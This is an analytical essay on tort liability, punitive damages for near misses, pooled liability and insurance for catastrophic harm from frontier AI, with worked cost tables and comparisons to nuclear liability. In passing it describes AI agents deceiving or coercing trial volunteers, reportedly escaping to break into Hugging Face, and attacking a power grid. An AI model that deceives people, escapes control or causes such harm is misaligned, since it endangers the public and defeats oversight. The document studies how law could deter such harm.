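Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A company with very few assets takes little or no care under either rule, but under negligence a company starts to take proper care while its assets are still smaller than the harm it could cause. This is because meeting the required standard removes its liability altogether, whereas precautions under strict liability only make a payment less likely. Absolute liability has the same weakness as strict liability, since removing the old defences makes the developer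 liable in more cases without giving it more money to pay with.

### A $200 billion catastrophe

Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue for negligence. He imagines a developer with $5 billion of assets that could choose among three safety regimes to reduce the chance of its model causing a $200 billion catastrophe. He does not calculate which regime the developer would choose, but his figures make the calculation possible. The developer's expected cost is its safety spending plus, if it would be liable, the chance of a catastrophe times the $5 billion it could lose.

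| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Negligence, courts require $50 million regime | Negligence, courts require $200 million regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
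| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

The most expensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the cheapest one, at a cost to itself of $60 million. Spending $190 million more would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm, but would reduce the developer's own expected losses by only $45 million.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two more expensive regimes, provided that courts' judgments of reasonable care reflect the reduction in risk. This works for the $50 million regime, because if courts treat it as reasonable care, the developer will adopt it to spend $50 million rather than $60 million. Courts don't have to be perfectly predictable. If they always hold a developer liable for choosing the $10 million regime, the developer will still prefer the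 $50 million one as long as courts would excuse that choice more than 60% of the time.

But negligence law cannot make this developer adopt the $200 million regime. With no precautions, it expects to lose only $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million to escape liability. If courts require the most expensive regime, the developer will ignore the requirement and choose the cheapest one. It would take more care under a less demanding standard, but judges would then have to lower the standard for defendants who cannot pay, which negligence law does not ordinarily do.

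A richer developer would behave better under either rule:

| Regime | Assets needed under negligence, if courts require the regime | Assets needed under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| $200 million | $30 billion | $37.5 billion |

Negligence therefore produces more care only if the developer's assets fall between the two figures in a given row, as they happen to in Ramakrishnan's example. Strict liability can produce more care when the developer is rich and the courts require too little. A developer with $100 billion would choose the $200 million regime under strict liability, but under negligence it would choose only the $50 million one if courts accepted that as enough.

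Insolvency also removes most of strict liability's effect on activity levels. Even with the best precautions, the release would cost society $400 million. But under strict liability, this developer would go ahead if the release earned it more than $60 million before safety costs, only $10 million more than it would need under negligence with the $50 million standard.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

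The calculation assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, cares only about its average profit, and carries no insurance. It also assumes that victims can prove causation, and that a bankrupt developer loses the full $5 billion, even though any money it had spent on safety would reduce what victims could collect.

Shavell avoided that complication by treating care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, concludes that when care costs money, companies take more of it under strict liability than under negligence. That would undermine Ramakrishnan's argument as a general claim, but it barely affects his own example, where the $50 million regime uses up only 1% of the developer's assets. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also dispute the older view that negligence works better when damage exceeds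 the injurer's assets. They model several kinds of precaution and find that negligence can be worse than strict liability, equally good or better.

The case for negligence is stronger for precautions that make a catastrophe smaller rather than less likely. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the more cautious release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence it has some reason, since a jury might excuse that choice. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence lets a company's lawyers tell its managers that good safety practices offer some protection from ruin. Under strict liability, they could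 say this only of precautions that make a disaster less likely.

### What developers could pay

The leading developers are much richer than the one in the example. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported about $325 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of 2024, and a share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion. A company with that much to lose would choose the $200 million regime under strict liability, and also under negligence if courts required that regime. It could also easily afford the regime. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report that large American technology companies were on course to spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026.

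A developer's valuation indicates what its owners could lose better than what victims could collect. Much of OpenAI's value depends on profits that investors expect in the future, and those expectations might collapse after a catastrophe. Developers also rent much of their computing power, so victims could not seize it. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular property are generally paid from it before injured people are. Liability could therefore deter a developer quite well but compensate its victims for only a small part of their losses.

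Friedman illustrates the size of a catastrophe with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The richest developers might be able to pay for damage on Katrina's scale, but a company worth $500 billion could pay only about 3% of the pandemic's cost, even if it could sell everything at full value. The judgment-proof problem therefore arises for the largest companies mainly in disasters on the scale of a pandemic, while a single serious cyberattack could be enough to cause it for a small company that publishes powerful open-weight models.

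A company can also limit the assets it could lose by putting risky work in a subsidiary, a problem the Indian government faced with Union Carbide. Shavell suggests making parent companies liable, which reduces risk if the parent has money to lose and can control what the subsidiary does. The ARCH Act would make a parent liable only if it manages the developer's work from day to day.

### Punitive damages for near misses

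A court cannot collect damages for human extinction, and it may be unable to collect more than a fraction of the damages for a million deaths. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to "pull forward" this liability. When an AI model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked, in addition to compensation for the actual injuries.

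His main example is an AI agent that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The developer did not intend this, and could not have been sure that the model's willingness to deceive people would come to light through such limited harm. The break-in at Hugging Face might also qualify if a court found that OpenAI's escaped agents could have done far more harm.

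Suppose a release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm, none of which victims could recover. The expected uncompensated harm is $1 billion. If the release also has a 10% chance of producing a near miss, the award after a near miss should be $10 billion, because a 10% chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer $1 billion on average. The developer then has the same financial reason to reduce the risk as if it could pay for the catastrophe.

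In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives a formula for dividing the damages among several claimants:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*S* is the claimant's punitive award and *N* is the expected uncompensated harm. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm that the release was expected to cause. The last fraction compares *E*<sub>P</sub>, which measures how closely the claimant's injury is related to the catastrophic risk, with the average for all such injuries. If precautions that halve the chance of her injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by 10%, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 0.2.

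Weil defines *C*<sub>T</sub> as expected harm but suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm a model has actually done, which can make the award too low. Suppose the near miss injures one person and her compensation is $50 million. The expected compensable harm is 10% of that, or $5 million, which gives the correct award of $10 billion. Using the actual $50 million gives only $1 billion, so the developer would expect to pay a tenth of what it should.

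Near-miss damages can improve the developer's choice in Ramakrishnan's example even though the developer could not always pay the award. It could pay $5 billion of the $200 billion in harm, so the award would be based on the remaining $195 billion. The table assumes that courts estimate the risk correctly and that precautions do not affect the chance of a near miss. It leaves out ordinary compensation for the near miss.

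| Safety spending | Developer's cost without punitive damages | With a 10% chance of a near miss | With a 1% chance of a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $600 million | $150 million |
| $10 million | $60 million | $560 million | $110 million |
| $50 million | $75 million | $575 million | $125 million |
| $200 million | $205 million | $400 million | $255 million |

If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the developer chooses the best regime, because the award against it would be $1.95 billion, which it could pay without going bankrupt, while under any cheaper regime the award would take all of its assets. If the chance is 1%, every award would exceed its assets, and the developer goes back to the $10 million regime. The best regime becomes its cheapest choice once the chance of a near miss reaches about 7%.

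The proposal thus depends on catastrophes being much rarer than the near misses that precede them. Weil estimates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten near misses, punitive damages probably cannot deal with the most extreme risks. The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents sometimes misbehave in limited ways, but nobody knows how many such incidents to expect before a disaster, or whether the most dangerous models would cause smaller incidents first.

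In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that a developer might eliminate the near misses without reducing the underlying danger. He would give heavy weight to how the two risks are related when setting the award. A rarer near miss also calls for a larger award, which offers some protection. But if the developer reduced the chance of a near miss from 10% to 0.1%, the correct award in the $1 trillion example would be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Large awards would also give companies a strong reason not to report near misses, many of which only they can discover.

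### What a jury could lawfully award

American courts ordinarily allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that took reasonable care would not owe them, even if it was strictly liable for the injury. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says courts are unlikely to drop the requirement, though state legislatures could. He notes that Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky had argued for basing punitive damages on the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, and that judges did not adopt the approach.

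The Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award against an insurer that owed $1 million in compensation. It observed that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Utah's highest court had justified the award partly on the ground that the company would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The U.S. Supreme Court found that this argument, which is very close to Weil's, had little to do with the harm the claimants had suffered. It also held that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise excessive award, so an American court could not use punitive damages to copy *Mehta*'s rule that payments rise with the size of the enterprise.

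If the claimant in the clinical trial received $50 million in compensation, a punitive award of nine times that amount would be $450 million. With a 10% chance of a near miss, the developer would expect to pay $45 million in punitive damages for a risk that should cost it $1 billion.

Weil's best precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An oil company had made a bogus claim to drilling rights to reduce the royalties it owed. The justices upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, and the lead opinion considered the millions of dollars the scheme could have cost. But the company had acted dishonestly, and the potential loss the opinion considered was mainly the claimants' own.

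A near miss with an AI model mostly endangers people outside the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming such people. The jury may consider the danger to them in judging how badly the defendant behaved, but it could hardly add up their expected deaths and charge the developer for them, as Weil's formula requires.

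Weil thinks a statute that warned companies in advance might satisfy much of the due process concern. The warning would help with fair notice, but it would not obviously overcome the rule against using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. A legislature would probably do better to let the state collect a civil penalty based on the risk to the public, although the Constitution's ban on excessive fines would still limit the penalty.

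Estimating that risk would be difficult. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then use only what the developer knew or should have known at release to estimate how likely the model is to be capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. He argues that juries need only be roughly right on average. That is reasonable for a company facing many cases, but one mistaken award of $10 billion could bankrupt a smaller developer.

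### Making other developers pay the rest

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, the rest of the industry would have to cover what the responsible developer cannot pay. He models it on the American funds through which insurance companies cover the obligations of a failed insurer. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which he suggests estimating from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI.

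He does not give an exact formula, but the principle is that other developers cover the shortfall in proportion to their risk scores. Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example causes the $200 billion catastrophe and pays its $5 billion. If three other developers have risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, they owe $97.5 billion, $58.5 billion and $39 billion. The victims recover the full $200 billion if all three can pay.

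One objection is that a developer will take more risks if its rivals cover its losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is to make those rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own assets. He also points out that companies already escape the losses they cannot pay for, at the public's expense. If rivals have to bear those losses, they gain a reason to stop one another from being reckless.

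The figures in the example support him. The developer's own costs do not change, so on its own it would still choose the $10 million regime. But if it adopted the $200 million regime, its rivals' expected bill would fall from $1.95 billion to $195 million. Switching would cost the developer $145 million after allowing for its lower risk of bankruptcy. The rivals could pay it that much and still save about $1.6 billion.

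To make such a bargain, they would have to inspect the developer's safety work and agree on how to divide the payment. Companies competing to build similar models may not want to let one another inspect their work, and each would prefer the others to pay. Friedman proposes safety agreements, outside audits and, if necessary, an antitrust exemption.

He also worries that bankruptcy could interrupt a developer's safety research or transfer its technology to a less scrupulous owner, so he considers having the others start paying before the developer's assets run out. This would bring back the moral hazard. If the developer in the example had to pay only the first $500 million, it would expect to lose $10 million with no precautions and $15 million with the $10 million regime, so it would take no precautions. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans, which would restore some of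 the developer's incentive to take precautions if it survived to repay them.

A more basic weakness of the allocation formula is that it uses computing power, parameters and revenue, which measure a company's size better than its safety. Friedman expects safer companies to owe less, but a developer that doubled its spending on safeguards would owe just as much as before, and one that built a dangerous model cheaply might owe very little. A formula based on audited safety measures would be fairer, though companies would then argue over the audits. If the catastrophe cost $16 trillion, the industry as a whole might not have enough assets to pay.

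### Minimum capital

A government could also require every frontier developer to hold a minimum amount of capital, which could be less than the largest possible harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, $37.5 billion would be enough to make the developer choose the best regime under strict liability, although the victims of a $200 billion catastrophe would still be more than $160 billion short. The developer would have to keep the capital available, because the requirement would achieve little if the company could spend the money on computer chips and then go bankrupt.

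Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that asset requirements can improve companies' decisions but may also exclude companies whose activities are worth having. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A rule requiring $2 million of assets would shut out an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. Among AI developers, a high requirement would favour the largest technology companies over smaller laboratories, including careful ones.

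Regulation does not depend on the developer's wealth. An official who knew the figures in the example could order the $200 million regime. Shavell cautions that regulators may not know which precautions to require, and that a company that obeys them still ignores the remaining harm when deciding how much of the activity to do. He also considers criminal penalties, since managers may fear prison even when their company has little left to lose, but imprisonment is costly for society. Compulsory insurance would suit his chemical plant better than a capital requirement, because the owner would pay a premium close to the expected loss instead of holding enough money to cover the worst accident.

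## Whether the liability can be insured

Compulsory insurance suits Shavell's chemical plant because its insurer also covers many other businesses, and few of them will have a bad accident in the same year. An insurer of frontier AI would cover only a handful of developers, and one accident could cost more than the insurer has. Absolute liability makes insurance harder still because it does not cap what a developer may owe.

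### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982, the insurance writer Baruch Berliner set out eight criteria for insurability, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) condenses into six. The criteria include random losses and a premium that both insurer and policyholder can accept. For frontier AI, the hardest questions are whether there are many similar policyholders, whether their losses occur at different times, whether anyone can estimate the odds of a loss, and whether the largest possible loss has a limit.

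Car insurance passes all these tests. Suppose an insurer covers a million drivers, each with a 1% chance a year of an accident that costs $10,000. It expects 10,000 accidents and $100 million of claims a year. If the accidents are independent, total claims will almost always be within about 3% of $100 million. The insurer can charge each driver slightly more than $100 and keep a small reserve for bad years.

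Frontier AI has too few developers for insurers to average losses across them, and several developers could easily have losses at the same time. A flaw in one model affects all of its customers at once, and a new jailbreak may work on several companies' models because they use similar methods. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, the developer's insurer might also face claims from factories and shops it had insured against lost business.

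The odds of an AI catastrophe are hard to estimate because none has happened yet and developers replace their models every few months. Insurers have sometimes coped with scarce data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) compares their record on several kinds of disaster. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

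Trout concludes that insurers are reasonably good at pricing the dangers they have thought of but miss the others. AI probably poses both kinds. Insurers can imagine a terrorist using a model to design a pathogen, but they may not foresee the harm that happens first.

Absolute liability does worst on the last test, a limit on the largest loss. An insurer can cap what the policy pays, but the developer remains liable for everything above the cap. Dropping the old legal defences has a more mixed effect. It makes claims easier to predict because the insurer no longer has to guess what a jury will consider reasonable care. But the insurer also has to cover the acts of strangers, which are harder to predict because criminals change their methods when a safeguard starts to work.

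### Why a fair premium is not enough

A developer with a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss would have an average loss of $100 million a year, the same as the million drivers. But in any year, its insurer would owe either nothing or $100 billion. If premiums equaled the average loss, the insurer would have to save them for a thousand years to cover the accident, which could happen in the first year.

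The insurer therefore has to raise the money from investors beforehand. If they put up $99.9 billion and want 5 percentage points more than they could earn on safe assets, the capital costs the insurer about $5 billion a year, or fifty times the expected loss. Insurers reduce this cost by using the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as earthquakes in Japan and hurricanes in Florida. This works less well if an AI accident would also produce claims on their other policies.

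Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of total cover, even when it combines several of the largest policies available. American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, which must cover unexpected losses of every kind. A single $100 billion claim would use up 9% of that surplus.

### The market in late 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. A policy that doesn't exclude AI may well pay for harm AI causes, which insurers call silent cover, and courts usually read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now adding explicit terms, which more often exclude AI than cover it.

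The exclusions that attracted the most interest come from ISO, which drafts standard policy wording and is owned by the data company Verisk. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three. The broadest stops a general liability policy from covering bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to cover for products and completed work. The definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code (quoted by the insurance agents' association Big “I” in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), so it covers nearly everything a frontier developer sells.

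The insurer Berkley wrote a still wider exclusion for professional liability policies and policies that protect directors. It applies to the development of AI as well as its use.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the insurers that apply these exclusions. A Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO wording told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many had adopted it. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that state regulators had approved more than 41% of the filings and rejected fewer than 1%, so regulators are unlikely to stop the trend. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described most insurers as still silent on AI. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional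 liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked theirs.

As insurers exclude AI risks, Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor a customer's AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the risk that remains, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It has raised $10 million, which could not support a large policy without other insurers' capital. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants government action to build a stronger market. He is mainly concerned that businesses will hesitate to adopt AI they can't insure, which is a different problem from paying the victims of a catastrophe.

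Frontier developers generally hold the same kinds of policy as other technology companies. Trout lists professional cover for faulty technology, general liability and cyber insurance. Brokers told him that these would probably pay for most of the AI losses seen so far. But he is almost certain that the policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave many of the worst cases uninsured. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower.

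When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that its insurance policies may be too small for the harm AI could do, and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover it, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise.

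Companies that sell shares have good legal reasons to mention every conceivable risk, so the warning alone is weak evidence. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is better evidence, because insurance did not pay for all of it, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company has also given indemnities with no upper limit. A regional blackout could certainly exceed a leading developer's cover if a copyright dispute can.

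Trout asked insurers what they would charge to cover AI catastrophes. They thought a few specialists might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout. Trout expects that nobody would sell a policy much above $500 million. A $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, but if the chance of a full payout were 0.1% a year, the average annual loss would be only $500,000. Insurers may charge more because they think the danger is much greater than that, or because they want to be paid for their uncertainty and the capital they would tie up.

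### How nuclear liability is insured

Insurers faced much the same difficulty with nuclear power in the 1950s. Utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide enough of it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act.

American law imposes strict liability on nuclear operators indirectly, by requiring them to waive most of their defences after a serious release of radiation. The waived defences include those based on the operator's own care and on the victim's conduct, so the liability is close to absolute.

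**Channelling** directs the claims to the operator. Under the international nuclear conventions, victims can generally sue only the operator. In the United States they can still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance covers whoever is liable, so the financial result is similar. Victims don't have to find out whether the operator or the maker of a pump was at fault.

The operator must also carry insurance. For large reactors, the Act's text, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires as much as private sources will sell. Insurers pooled their capacity to provide this cover, and now do so through a joint company, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

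If an accident costs more than the private insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors contribute equally to **pooled payments**, regardless of who caused the accident. They pay only afterwards, in annual instalments, so some victims might wait years for their money.

As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act caps total liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap therefore depends on what insurers and operators can provide, not on how much damage a reactor could do.

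The last element of nuclear accident insurance is the state. In 1957 private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover, and the government promised a further $500 million. Amendments in 1975 began to replace the government's layer with pooled payments from the operators. For accidents above the cap, Congress has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but has not committed a specific amount.

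| Source of payment | Current amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Pooled payments by operators: $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| Congress, for damage above the cap | No fixed amount |

The reactor figures come from the Congressional Research Service (2025) and total about $15.5 billion. The American Nuclear Society puts the total at about $16.1 billion, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts it at more than $16 billion. Most of the difference comes from a possible 5% surcharge on the pooled payments.

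European countries rely more openly on public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the tiers under the Paris Convention: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the country where the reactor stands, and €300 million from the member countries together. The total of €1.5 billion is about a tenth of the American figure, mainly because no European pool has as many reactors as the American one, which has 95.

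If there were five frontier AI developers and each owed $158 million after a catastrophe, the pool would hold only $790 million. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to owe $3 billion. Alphabet could easily pay that, but a start-up might not be able to.

### What the scheme did for safety, and what the cap subsidises

No American nuclear accident has required the pooled payments. Insurers paid about $71 million for the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, well within the private insurance available at the time. The insurance scheme is only one possible reason for this good record, since the government also regulates reactors closely.

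ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge for those that rate poorly. Its ratings tend to agree with the regulator's reports and the industry's private safety index, which suggests that they reflect real differences in plant safety.

Trout also cites a 1981 study which inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. An official study had put the figure at one in 20,000 years. A later analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. That may be partly luck, because premiums also pay for capital and uncertainty, and so overstate how likely the insurers thought an accident was.

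The nuclear industry improved its own supervision mainly after Three Mile Island, when operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and spread good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how INPO once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing the board and the regulator warnings that the two executives had ignored. Operators had shared liability for one another's accidents since 1975, but Trout acknowledges that they created no effective body of this kind until after a disaster.

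Insurance gave INPO some of its power, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO. However, it mainly insures operators against lost output and damage to their own plants. Its members have an obvious interest in protecting reactors worth billions of dollars. A developer whose agent attacks somebody else's power grid may suffer no damage to its own property, so the nuclear precedent is weaker evidence for liability insurance than it first appears.

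The cap is a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against damage above it, and victims or taxpayers bear that risk instead. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) puts the value of the subsidy at less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor. It is small because very large accidents are so unlikely. For the AI developer with a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss, a $16 billion cap would remove liability for $84 million of expected harm a year. The real probability for AI is unknown, so nobody can tell how large the subsidy would be.

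### Trout's capped liability for AI

In 2024 Trout proposed adapting the nuclear scheme to the developers of frontier models. They would bear strict, limited and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A legislature might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as biological weapons) or the things harmed (such as critical infrastructure).

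Trout's version of strict liability would remove most defences based on the developer's carefulness or the victim's conduct. Victims would still have to limit their losses where they could, and could not recover for harm they had wrongfully caused. He does not list the act of a stranger among the defences, but he suggests counting incidents that involve chemical and biological weapons, so he presumably expects developers to pay when a criminal misuses a model. His rule is therefore fairly close to *Mehta*'s on defences and differs mainly in the cap.

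He favors the cap partly because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. A cap set well above those assets, with compulsory insurance up to that level, would therefore increase what victims receive. Without a cap, he thinks, premiums would be prohibitive. He also doubts that a limit much higher than $200 billion would make a developer take more care, and expects that the developer would do less instead. He wants to keep premiums affordable because AI benefits people who don't pay for it, a concern Ramakrishnan shares.

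Exclusive liability would reduce the capital insurers need. If the developer, the cloud provider and the integrator could all owe damages for the same blackout, each would buy its own policy, and insurers would have to set aside capital several times for one event. With a single liable party, they would set it aside only once. The disadvantage is that an integrator that gave an agent control of the grid without human approval would owe the victims nothing.

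The definition of a critical occurrence would cause disputes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that parties may disagree over what counts as an insurable AI incident and how much cover each level of severity requires. Nuclear incidents are easier to identify, because radiation is easy to detect and almost always comes from a nuclear site. A cyberattack may involve several models and a human criminal, and the insurer would have a strong incentive to argue that it was not an AI incident.

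### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance weakens a company's incentive to take care. Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this moral hazard. Insurers can charge careless companies more, inspect companies, require certain precautions before covering them, fund safety research, and lobby for stricter laws, as American car insurers did when they campaigned for compulsory airbags.

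Trout finds that insurers work hardest at prevention when they cover a few large companies against catastrophes. An insurer can learn from thousands of small claims as they come in, but a $10 billion claim is too expensive to learn from. Specialised insurers are better at prevention than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, are best because their members benefit from every accident they avoid. An insurer with little competition has more reason to pay for safety research, because rivals can't use the results to win its customers. In studies of pollution insurance, cover against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm, while cover against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased it.

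The liability rule also affects how insurers try to reduce what they pay. They can prevent accidents or help their customers win lawsuits. Trout cites research by the law professors Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging findings about a breach. Under negligence, an insurer that covered a whole industry might even prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge reasonable care by what the industry normally does. Strict liability makes such tactics much less useful. Absolute liability would leave the insurer even fewer defenses, although it could still dispute causation.

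Schwarcz and Wolff are sceptical about AI insurance for another reason. Cyber insurers have struggled to tell well-protected companies from badly protected ones, and frontier models are harder to assess than office networks. Trout replies that even a premium based on crude measures, such as the scale of a company's operations, would discourage the company from doing too much of a risky activity. He adds that insurers can require precautions without pricing them exactly, as cyber insurers do when they insist on two-step login.

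Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though it did not fund the article. He is candid about failures, and his evidence suggests that a specialised insurer covering a few developers against catastrophes might well make them more careful. It gives much less reason to expect ordinary business policies to have that effect.

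### Capped and uncapped liability compared

Ramakrishnan's example of a developer that has $5 billion of assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe shows what a cap would change. Suppose the law requires the developer to buy $20 billion of cover, about the most that any company can get. The table gives the developer's own expected cost. In the third and fourth columns, the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, so safer developers get lower premiums. In the last column, it charges every developer the same premium, which the table leaves out.

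| Safety spending | No insurance, no cap | $20 billion of cover, no cap | $20 billion of cover and a $20 billion cap | Same cover and cap, flat premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $500 million | $400 million | $0 |
| $10 million | $60 million | $260 million | $210 million | $10 million |
| $50 million | $75 million | $175 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | $205 million | $225 million | $220 million | $200 million |

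If the insurance premium follows the risk, this developer chooses the $50 million regime instead of the $10 million one, with or without the cap. If the insurer can't tell safe developers from dangerous ones, the cap becomes harmful, because under it the developer has nothing of its own at stake and takes no precautions. Without the cap, it would still have its $5 billion to lose and would choose the $10 million regime as before.

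For a rich developer, the cap does harm even if the insurer prices the risk perfectly. A company with $300 billion of assets and no cap would choose the $200 million regime, which is best for society, because it would pay for the whole catastrophe. With a $20 billion cap, it would choose the $50 million regime, and the expected cost to society would rise from $400 million to $1.05 billion.

Trout's argument that a company's ability to pay already limits its liability is therefore sound for start-ups but not for the richest developers. In 2025 he himself concluded that companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could survive a $20 billion liability, while several start-ups could not, and that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He now puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that benefits competitors.

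Insurers also do not need a legal cap to limit their own exposure, because a maximum in the policy does that. A legal cap would also protect the developer's remaining assets. This might encourage investment, but it is a poor answer to Ramakrishnan's concern about unpaid benefits. A developer that makes its chatbot refuse medical questions is worried about ordinary lawsuits, which a cap on catastrophic liability would not affect.

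Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable without fault and without limit, but it required insurance or other security of only 120 billion yen for a site like Fukushima Daiichi. Compensation for the 2011 disaster there has exceeded 10 trillion yen. The operator, TEPCO, could not have paid this alone, so the government advanced the money, took control of the company, and arranged for it and other utilities to repay much of the sum over many years. Victims were not confined to a capped fund, and shareholders lost most of their investment. But the government had not charged TEPCO beforehand for the full risk of having to provide this money.

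A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring developers to buy as much insurance as the market can provide and leaving them liable for everything above it. That would preserve the richest companies' incentives and give the victims of smaller ones a fund to claim on. A cap would make more sense if careful developers were leaving the market solely because of the liability above their cover.

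### Making insurance compulsory

An overconfident developer will not buy enough insurance voluntarily. Trout argued in 2024 that a compulsory premium turns a distant and uncertain cost into an annual bill, which the developer must pay regardless of what its founder believes about the risk.

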